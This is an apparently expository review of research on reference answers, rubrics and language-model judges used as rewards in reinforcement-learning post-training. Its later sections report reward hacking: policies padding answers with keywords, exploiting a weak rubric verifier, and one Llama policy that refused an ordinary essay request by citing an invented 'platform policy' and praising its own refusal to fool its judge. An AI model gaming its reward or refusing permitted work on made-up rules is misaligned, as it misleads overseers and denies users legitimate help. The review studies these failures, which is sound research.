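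The last row of the table shows a policy exploiting its reward. When the content reward was just the share of keywords found, the policy wrote very long answers to include as many keywords as possible, and its score fell below that of the policy with no content reward. The style checks still applied, but they made up only half of the reward, and failing a length check loses only that check's share of that half. A very long answer can therefore earn more reward overall if the extra text contains enough keywords.

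### Closeness to the references and diversity

The policy came to resemble the references. On 1,000 new prompts, the semantic similarity between its answers and the references averaged 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the SFT policy, and its BLEU was at least as high. On training prompts, the SFT policy was closer (0.85 against 0.84). Jiang and colleagues conclude that SFT memorizes while RLVRR generalizes. On new prompts, then, a policy that received only scores was at least as close to the references as one that had learned to reproduce reference texts word by word. These figures don't separate shared facts from shared style. But the style reward leveled off after about 60 steps while the content reward kept rising slowly, so the policy seems to have learned the style first.

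Answers grew longer early in training, then got shorter and leveled off, whereas answers from a policy trained with a reward model kept getting longer. The length checks probably explain the difference, because they fail answers much longer than the reference.

To test whether the method makes answers more uniform, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and computed Self-BLEU, the overlap among a policy's own answers. Lower values mean more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, close to the reward-model policy (23.9) and Alibaba's own tuned version (23.7), so the policy didn't collapse to one answer per prompt. However, Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether answers to different prompts share the same layout and stock phrases, which is the form reference mimicry would most likely take.

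### Rewarding an author's style

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) made resemblance in style the main goal. They trained separate policies to write like Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Thomas Hardy and Charles Dickens. The reference was a passage of about 1,500 words from one of the novelist's books, and the policy had to write a story of similar length with a different plot. There was no correct content to match, so the reference mattered only for its style.

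The judge was an embedding model that Liu and colleagues had trained to tell whether two passages have the same author. They compared passages within one genre so that the subject matter would give little away. On average, the trained judge gave passages by the same author a similarity of 0.68 and passages by different authors 0.27. The reward was

r = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

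The style term was the judge's similarity score. For content, a small language model graded coherence, characterization and readability from 1 to 9, which Liu and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 0.9. Completeness covered length and a required closing line. Raising the similarity score from the level typical of texts by different authors to the level typical of texts by the same author adds 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.24, to the reward. Raising the content grade from worst to best adds at most 0.27, so a policy could gain almost as much from matching the style as from improving coherence, characterization and readability.

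Liu and colleagues rescaled similarity so that 1 means as similar as the top quarter of same-author pairs. The policies reached 0.98 for Austen, 0.96 for Twain, 0.82 for Hardy and 0.81 for Dickens. GPT-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training, scored between 0.37 and 0.66. However, these scores come from the same judge that supplied the reward.

It is less clear what the policies learned. According to Liu and colleagues, the policies struggled with the French phrases in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and with Hardy's dialect and archaic words. The judge began as a semantic search model and may still partly reward shared vocabulary or subject matter. Liu and colleagues also warn that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings. The reported results include only style scores, so we don't know whether the stories' coherence and characterization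 improved or worsened.

### Checklists that replace the reference

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) uses a language model to read the reference once and write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that prompt. During training, the judge receives the rubric but not the reference, so the reference's phrasing and length can affect the reward only if a criterion mentions them.

A rubric can require more than the reference contains. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answers "ethanol" in a single sentence. The rubric has seven criteria, including explanations of polarity and of "immulcifiers", a garbled word copied from the question. A rubric can also copy details from the reference. In a medical example, the reference recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, and an essential criterion requires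 that dose. If the dose were wrong, the rubric would reward answers that repeated the error.

Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward adds up the weights of those met: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall. In the implicit version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10.

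They compared these with a judge that graded the answer from 1 to 10 against the reference itself. Later experiments with judges that compare whole answers with a reference use similar set-ups. Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The implicit rubric reward beat a judge without a reference by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. They report only "small but consistent gains" over the judge with the reference.

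In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the judge the reference added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric significantly surpasses the judge with the reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. That could easily be noise, since a run that appears to have the same set-up as the 35.9% run scores 37.2% in another of their tables. The 4.2-point gain is more convincing, but HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which may favor policies trained on rubrics,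 and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the test judge. The comparison also uses only scores, so it doesn't show whether the policy trained with the reference had copied the references' style.

### When the policy exploits the rubric

Longer training with a weak judge can undo part of the gain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using either a weak or a strong verifier to judge whether answers met the criteria. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*. On medical answers, it agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria, compared with 92% for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

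With the weak verifier, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 25% of its gain over the starting model. The verifier's reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score climbed to 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

The rubrics did come from reference answers, though less directly than those of Gunjal and colleagues. They belong to the dataset presented in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote criteria for each prompt using a reference response, and the criteria from several models were then merged. A model was then given two high-scoring responses and added stricter criteria based on what made them exceptional. The policy was therefore rewarded for meeting requirements based on features of strong answers.

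Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation every 25 steps as the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typically, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or gave credit for merely mentioning the right topic. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise with the weak verifier.

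This is judge exploitation, and a better verifier reduces it. A second problem remained even with the strong verifier. When the three panel models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the starting model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long. For the comparison without a rubric, the models were told to count false claims and penalize padding, which may have widened the gap, and no people rated these pairs.

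The rubrics help explain the longer answers. They contain about 26 criteria per prompt, and 90.2% of their weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% rewards accuracy or the absence of something undesirable. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Covering more criteria takes more words anyway, so the growth in length is not evidence that the policy copied the length of the reference responses.

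The policy also learned only a small part of what the rubrics contain. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the starting model's prompt, the panel gave its answers 0.75. The policy trained with the weak verifier never scored that high without the rubric in its prompt. The model could already satisfy most criteria when it knew them, but the reward gave it little information about them.

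The shortage of penalties was partly deliberate. In the RubricHub experiments, adding negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria, so they kept only positive ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out pitfall criteria made no difference (37.2% either way). But 76% of HealthBench's rubric weight also rewards what a response includes, so tests on HealthBench may understate the value of penalties for errors and padding.

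## How closely LLM judges follow the reference they are shown

A rubric keeps the reference out of the judge's prompt, but many developers include the reference because a judge makes fewer mistakes when it has a correct answer to compare with. The policy's reward then depends on how the judge uses the reference. The judge may treat the reference's claims as true and mark down any answer that contradicts them. Or it may favor answers that share the reference's phrases, order or layout.

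A judge may follow the reference's content or its wording. Suppose the reference is "The drug raises blood pressure in adults", but the drug lowers it. A judge that defers to the reference's content will reject every correct answer. If the reference is instead the correct "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults", a judge that prefers its wording will grade an answer that repeats that sentence above "Adults who take it see their blood pressure fall". Several studies have measured how much judges defer to content by changing the reference while keeping the answers the same, but there is less evidence on whether judges prefer the reference's wording.

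### Grading with and without a reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 answers from six language models to 200 questions, 40 in mathematics and reasoning and 160 in business and finance. Three analysts labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers. Each judge graded without a reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one a person had written or corrected. The table shows how closely three of these judges agreed with the analysts (Cohen's kappa), separated by whether the judge could itself answer the question.

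| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that the judge got wrong, its grades without a reference were little better than chance, and a human reference raised agreement to between 0.56 and 0.81. The margins of error, around 0.1, are too small to explain these differences. A reference written by the judge itself helped much less, and it lowered agreement from 0.30 to 0.16 when GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers to a question it could not solve. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same danger, that a judge confident in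 its own wrong answer will use it to penalize answers that may be correct.

Model-written references are often wrong on hard questions. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of those references incorrect or inconsistent. One of them drops a minus sign and gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3.

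When Yan and colleagues removed the reference, a short gold answer, from the prompts of 12 judges, 11 became less accurate, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The exception, a Llama model with one billion parameters, did worse than guessing with or without the reference. A rule-based program for comparing mathematical answers was 67.0% accurate overall but only 51.6% accurate when the answer was a string of words, so a language model is hard to replace for answers in words.

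These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the labelers relied on the same references as the judge. Krumdick and colleagues' analysts saw the human reference, and Yan and colleagues define correctness as agreement with the reference. Showing the judge a faulty reference would therefore still bring it closer to the labels. Careful checking limits the problem, and Krumdick and colleagues verified each business and finance answer at least twice. But measuring the harm a reference does requires labels from people who don't depend on it, or references that are known to be false.

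### When the reference is wrong

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested false references on 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote one answer to each question, and three human markers graded the answers using the correct solutions. Five current models then marked the same answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one.

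To make the false solutions, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 change the correct answer in one of five ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or shifting it by a factor of ten. The formatting stayed the same. In both conditions where the judge saw a solution, they prompted it to compare the answer with the solution and to be strict about what earns credit.

The error in the table is the average distance between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the human markers'.

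| Judge | Error: blind | Error: correct solution | Error: false solution | Rank correlation: blind | Rank correlation: false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.619 |

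Every judge did much worse with a false solution than with no solution. Performance worsened most on the 652 answers to which human markers had given full marks. On these, the error was between 0.29 and 0.60 with the false solution, compared with about 0.04 to 0.12 in the other two conditions. These answers could only be marked too low, so an error of 0.60 means that the judge withheld 60% of the marks. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

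Yeadon and colleagues point out that the false solutions left the ranking largely intact. This is less reassuring for training than for exams, because they had only one answer per question. Their correlations therefore compare answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares several answers to the same question. A false solution lowers the marks of all the correct answers to its question and may put a wrong answer above them. A correlation of 0.744 across questions doesn't measure how often that happens.

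The judges did not always defer to the reference. Even the most deferential judge gave correct answers about 40% of the marks on average. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges rejected many correct answers when the reference was slightly incorrect, but not when it was completely unrelated to the question. The judges still accepted some answers that contradicted the wrong reference, usually because they wrongly treated the answer as matching it. In a few cases, the judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

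*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports more resistance. It swaps the reference answer for a different one and finds that judges often don't follow the new answer when it conflicts with what they know. The paper counts this as a failure because the judge's task was to apply the reference it had, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count following an incorrect reference as the failure. Both results can be true. A judge may well recognize a swapped answer to a factual question as absurd, but it can detect a doubled force or a flipped sign only by working through the problem. The physics judges had to return a mark without first writing out any reasoning, which gave them little chance to work through it. If this explanation is right, a policy is most likely to be rewarded for repeating a reference's mistake when the mistake is plausible and the question is hard.

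### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference can also be incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied short factual questions whose references are lists of accepted answers. While developing their own grader, they found 26 answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but their annotators judged factually correct. On average, judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1, while judges given facts retrieved for the question scored them between 0.645 and 0.780.

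These are only 26 answers, chosen because the references had failed, so they show how a judge behaves in such cases but not how common they are. A yes-or-no judge that was shown the references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 development answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

Feng and colleagues then ran a larger test on 998 new answers written by five question-answering systems. Annotators labeled 400 of them by looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. By their estimate, about 30% of the answers that the dataset marks as incorrect are correct, while about 4% of those it marks as correct are incorrect. The table shows how much credit each scorer gave to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

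| Scorer | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Feng and colleagues propose a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches the references and otherwise consults Wikipedia evidence retrieved using only the question. FactForm withheld half as much credit from correct answers as the five-point judge did, and gave wrong answers about the same credit. Feng and colleagues made this comparison themselves, but they finalized the grader and the analysis before labeling the new answers.

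The judges were thus too strict rather than too lenient. They gave wrong answers low scores, but nobody had written those answers to fool a judge. A policy in training learns to repeat whatever the judge mistakenly rewards, and some policies have learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### Content or wording?

Some judges prefer the reference's wording because their prompt tells them to. *AI University* (2025), which builds a learning assistant for an engineering course, asks a judge which of two models' answers better aligns with a professor's answer. The judge must consider only whether an answer uses the same key terms and phrases, follows the same order of ideas and gives the same examples, so correctness is not a criterion. This may be a sensible way to check whether an assistant sounds like the course, but a policy trained on this judge would be rewarded directly for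 imitating the reference.

Most judge prompts contain no such instruction, and it is harder to know whether their judges favor similar wording anyway. A controlled test would show the judge one reference and four answers: a correct one in the reference's phrasing, a correct paraphrase, a wrong one in the reference's phrasing and a wrong paraphrase. The difference in score between the two correct answers would measure the preference for wording, and comparing the two wrong answers would show whether the reference's phrasing can make the judge miss an error. None of these studies ran that test, but several of their results provide indirect evidence.

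The false physics solutions kept the formatting of the correct ones and changed one thing, typically a number or a sign. A scorer that rewarded shared words would have given a correct answer almost the same score against either version, as ROUGE-L did with "lowers" and "raises". The judges scored the correct answer much lower against the false version, so they were responding mainly to the content of the reference.

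Krumdick and colleagues instead varied who wrote the reference. Judges agreed with the analysts more when given human-written references than when given GPT-4o's, but the gap narrowed when the GPT-4o references were limited to those that people had judged correct. The researchers infer that human references are useful because they are correct, not because of their style. This is reasonable for their yes-or-no grading task, but it concerns the judge's overall accuracy. Two references in different styles could produce the same agreement even if each slightly favored different answers.

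They also found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, and that the gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written the reference itself. Judges may prefer familiar phrasing, or a model may make the same mistake in its answer and its reference, so that the two agree. The result does not separate the effect of wording from that of content.

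The evidence is clearer that judges sometimes reject a correct answer because of its form. Yan and colleagues report that judges often mark an answer wrong for listing values in a different order from the reference, even when the order is irrelevant, and reject unsimplified expressions that are mathematically equal to the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fits this account. It was 94.8% for numerical answers in general but 87.1% for answers with several values, and 93.3% for specific strings but 85.3% for strings that must be compared by meaning. Wrong acceptances also lower these accuracies, so excessive strictness about form can explain only part of each drop.

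When the judges in the physics study were shown the correct solution, the number of wrong answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. But the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that an explicit solution may provide a stricter template for rejecting valid phrasings. In one of their examples, every judge gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4.

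A rise from 9 to 12 could be chance, but the averages show the same imbalance. When Yeadon and colleagues averaged the five judges' marks, showing the judges the correct solution reduced the error over all answers from 0.127 to 0.083. The error on the 652 fully correct answers rose from 0.079 to 0.084, which implies that it fell from about 0.19 to 0.08 on the other 499. The solution helped the judges catch mistakes but didn't help them recognize correct answers that were written differently.

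These tests all used questions with a fairly definite answer. For longer writing, Yeadon and colleagues had the same models mark 55 scripts, each containing five physics essays of about 300 words. A guide to the relevant course content only reduced the average error from 13.4 to 12.9 marks out of 100. Adding five example scripts with their human marks reduced it to 3.2, but the rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero throughout, so the judges had learned what mark an essay usually gets but not which essays were better.

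The human markers barely agreed with one another on how to rank the essays either (their average correlation was 0.05), so the study can't establish whether the judges' rankings were bad. It does show that examples can make a judge look accurate without making it better at comparing answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that has only learned how high to mark overall is no more useful for training than before.

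### What each kind of deference pays for

A judge that follows the reference's content rewards the policy for giving the same answer. That answer is usually correct, and when Yan and colleagues used several judges as rewards, the more accurate ones led to larger gains in mathematics. When the reference is wrong, the policy can earn the reward only by making the same mistake without seeing the reference.

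In the triangle example, the faulty reference answer is zero. If seven of eight sampled answers give the correct area and one drops the minus sign and gets zero, a fully deferential judge rewards only the wrong answer. GRPO then assigns that answer an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer −0.38. If no sample contains the mistake, all eight receive zero reward and the policy learns nothing from the question.

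Isolated mistakes in the references therefore mostly waste training prompts. A policy can learn only the mistakes that recur across many references and already appear occasionally in its own samples, such as outdated facts or a particular model's habitual errors. References written by a model similar to the policy seem riskier because the two are more likely to share such errors.

Incomplete references instead encourage the policy to give the most conventional answer, because it loses reward for a correct answer that the reference's author did not think of. A policy that does this gives less varied answers, though not necessarily less accurate ones.

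The physics results put a rough limit on how much an answer to a short question can gain from its wording. With the correct solution in the prompt, the five judges deducted an average of 8.4% of the marks from fully correct answers. Phrasing closer to the solution's could have gained those answers at most that 8.4%, far less than they gained by being correct, and some of the marks must have been lost for other reasons.

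Even a small premium can influence the policy, since GRPO turns small reward differences between equally correct answers into full-sized updates. These studies provide no estimate of the premium's size for judges that grade or compare long answers.

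## Preference training with judges that see a reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models trained on the choices of a judge that saw a reference with the same models trained on the choices of a judge that didn't. Training with the judge that saw the reference led to higher benchmark scores. The results make it unlikely that the policies improved by copying the references' words, but they don't rule out that the policies improved partly by adopting the references' style.

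### From references to preference pairs

The two policies were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning on a public collection of prompts and answers. Both trained on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a common dataset for preference training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer for each prompt, at a total cost of about $40.

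1. SFT trains the model on the references for two passes.
2. The resulting model writes five answers to each prompt.
3. A copy of that model acts as the judge. It receives the prompt, the reference and two answers, and picks the better answer. It compares all ten pairs among the five answers, which gives each answer an average score.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and the policy trains once on all the pairs.

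The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Write w for the preferred answer, l for the rejected answer, π for the policy's probability of an answer, and π₀ for the starting model's, which here means the model after SFT. For each pair, DPO computes a margin m and a loss:

m = β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]

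loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

At first the policy and the starting model are identical, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.14 and the loss is 0.63. As the margin grows, the pair's effect on the policy shrinks toward zero. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model before that happens. Shi and colleagues tried values between 0.005 and 0.1 and kept the best value for each method.

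The DPO loss depends on which answer won, but not by how much. If all five answers are correct, the best and the worst still form a pair, and at the start of training that pair counts as much as one in which an answer is wrong. Small differences in style can therefore have as large an effect as differences in correctness, as they can in GRPO.

### What the judge's prompt rewards

The judge's prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct and gives the judge three ways to use it. The judge should check the facts in each answer against it, "compare how closely an output matches this successful Reference Output", and discourage content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". The first instruction concerns correctness, the second could cover anything from substance to tone, and the third ties the length of a good answer to the length of the reference. The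 prompt for the judge without a reference also includes accuracy and brevity as criteria but lacks these three instructions.

Other developers define the reference's role less strictly. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a judge prompt includes the reference only as additional context, and the judge must still evaluate the entire response.

Shi and colleagues also wrote a prompt, RefMatch, that tells the judge to pick the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. With GPT-4o's answers as references, 11 open models using this prompt agreed with human preferences 77.7% of the time on average, compared with 79.1% using the main prompt and 73.7% without a reference. A judge told mainly to match the reference can look accurate because, in these datasets, people usually prefer the answer closer to GPT-4o's. The training results don't include a policy trained with RefMatch,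 so they don't show what happens when the judge explicitly rewards imitation.

### Scores with and without the reference

The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. Each row after the second is for the SFT model after DPO training, with a different scorer choosing the pairs. ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data and needs no reference.

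| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
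| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The preprint's abstract reports average gains over SFT of 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, and average gains over the judge without a reference of 5.3 and 3.6 points. The scores in the table give the same averages. The abstract that Shi and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same four scores for the judge with the reference but omits the average gains.

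The larger pair of gains is weak evidence about the effect of putting references in the judge's prompt, because training with a judge that saw no reference produced about three quarters of the improvement. The smaller pair isolates the reference's contribution. On AlpacaEval, that contribution is well outside the reported margins of less than one point. On Arena-Hard, the margins are two to three points, so Qwen's gain of 2.3 could be noise. The table also gives only one score per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

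### Could copying explain the gain?

Much of the policies' total improvement comes from training them to imitate the references. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose by 48 points, of which SFT on the references accounts for 29, DPO with a judge that had no reference for another 14, and adding the reference to the judge's prompt for fewer than 6. Before the judge compared any answers, SFT had already trained the policy for two passes to write like DeepSeek-V3. DPO therefore started from a policy that already wrote like the references, whether or not the judge saw them, and the question is whether showing them to the judge made the policy copy more.

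The ROUGE row is the best evidence that copying words doesn't explain the difference. ROUGE directly rewards words and word pairs shared with the reference, and it was tested with the same references and starting models as the judge. It added only 2.5 points to Llama's AlpacaEval score and 2.1 to Qwen's, compared with 19.2 and 21.2 for the judge with the reference. If the benchmark rewarded closer wording, ROUGE should have done much better. The contrast is weaker on Arena-Hard, where ROUGE added 9.9 and 10.9 points, about 60% of the gain from the judge with the reference.

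ROUGE and BERTScore both raised the policies' scores here, although they lowered GPT-4's ratings of tuned models in Li and colleagues' experiments. Better references may explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references here, scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, far above either policy.

Shi and colleagues sorted the benchmark prompts into four categories and found that the reference gave both policies a substantial advantage in coding and mathematics, where it can best help a judge tell a right answer from a wrong one. On creative tasks, where a reference does little to determine which answer is right, the advantage was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama. The Qwen result suggests that the reference helped the judge assess correctness. The Llama result is harder to explain that way, and Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama's more extensive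 earlier tuning helped it use references in open-ended tasks.

Length probably doesn't explain the AlpacaEval results, because the length-controlled scores adjust for the advantage that longer answers have with the judge. But the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of headings, lists or a confident tone. Shi and colleagues mention no comparable control for their Arena-Hard scores. They also don't report the length of the policies' answers or their overlap with the references.

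The benchmarks share the training signal's main weakness, which is that language models do the judging. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. If these judges favor DeepSeek-V3's style, a policy can score higher by imitating it. Shi and colleagues report no independent check of the trained policies.

They did repeat the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

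| Training with GPT-4o-mini's references | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| DPO, judge without reference | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| DPO, judge with reference | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Here the reference added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's judge, GPT-4o, comes from the same developer as the model that wrote the references, so it may have scored a familiar style higher. If so, SFT, which imitates those references more directly, should have scored higher than 40.7. The larger gain could also come from Arena-Hard's greater share of coding and mathematics, where references help judges most, but DeepSeek-V3's better references added only 4.9 points there. Neither explanation fits all the numbers, and one run per condition isn't enough to choose between them.

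### Why one round of DPO puts less pressure on the judge

The judge in this pipeline graded only answers written before DPO began, so it could not reward anything the policy learned to write during DPO. In online reinforcement learning such as GRPO, the judge keeps grading new answers, so a trick that earns a high reward once can become more common as training continues.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the judge always prefers. If we sample five answers for each of 60,000 prompts, about 300 of the 300,000 answers contain the phrase. The phrase then appears in the winning answer of roughly 0.5% of the preference pairs, and the policy learns from those pairs once. In online training, each increase in the phrase's frequency gives the judge more chances to reward it. If the frequency doubled every 50 steps, the phrase would appear in nearly every answer after 500 steps.

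Sampling fresh answers matters more than the number of updates. With 64 pairs per update, one pass over 60,000 pairs takes about 940 updates, comparable to some of the longer GRPO runs. If developers repeat DPO for several rounds, sampling and judging new answers before each one, the policy gets one more opportunity per round to build on a trick, which is still far fewer than in online training. Each pair also contributes little to training once the policy clearly separates its two answers.

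If the judge consistently but slightly favors answers laid out like the reference, this preference can affect the choice in many of the 60,000 pairs, and one pass is enough to teach it. A single round of DPO therefore protects less against reference mimicry than against judge exploitation through rare tricks, so the lack of a visible collapse in this experiment doesn't show that the policies didn't copy the reference.

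### Exploitation by policies whose judges had no reference

Longer online training produced much worse failures in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then used these models as judges in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. The non-reasoning judges returned a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first.

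All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

None of these judges saw a reference, so references can't have caused the failures. The judges' prompts contained the user's instruction, one or two answers and some general rules. In one variant, a non-reasoning judge also received a list of criteria, which gpt-oss-120b wrote using only the instruction and the rules. The policy exploited that judge too. Showing that a reference causes exploitation would require a matched judge that does better without it. In the one matched comparison available, by Shi and colleagues, the judge without the reference did worse on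 every benchmark.

The study also can't show that a reference would have helped. Shi and colleagues' judge answers immediately too, like the type that failed here. It may have avoided a similar failure because it had references or because training stopped after one pass of DPO, or the benchmarks may have missed the failure. Testing whether the reference helps would require two long GRPO runs with the same judge, one with the reference and one without.

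A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how well a policy trained with it would do. After fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the policy trained with the larger judge scored poorly under the gold-standard judge, while the Llama policy trained with the smaller one scored very well. So the higher accuracy that judges gain from references does not guarantee that they will remain reliable when used for training.

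The high scores did not reflect real improvement either. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, that Llama policy refused and claimed that a "platform policy" forbade essays. It then added an end-of-response marker and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge accepted this and suggested a score of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

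This means a high Arena-Hard score alone isn't enough to tell whether a policy is better or has learned to mislead language-model judges. The policies of Shi and colleagues probably didn't learn anything similar, since scores in the long GRPO runs only began to climb steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

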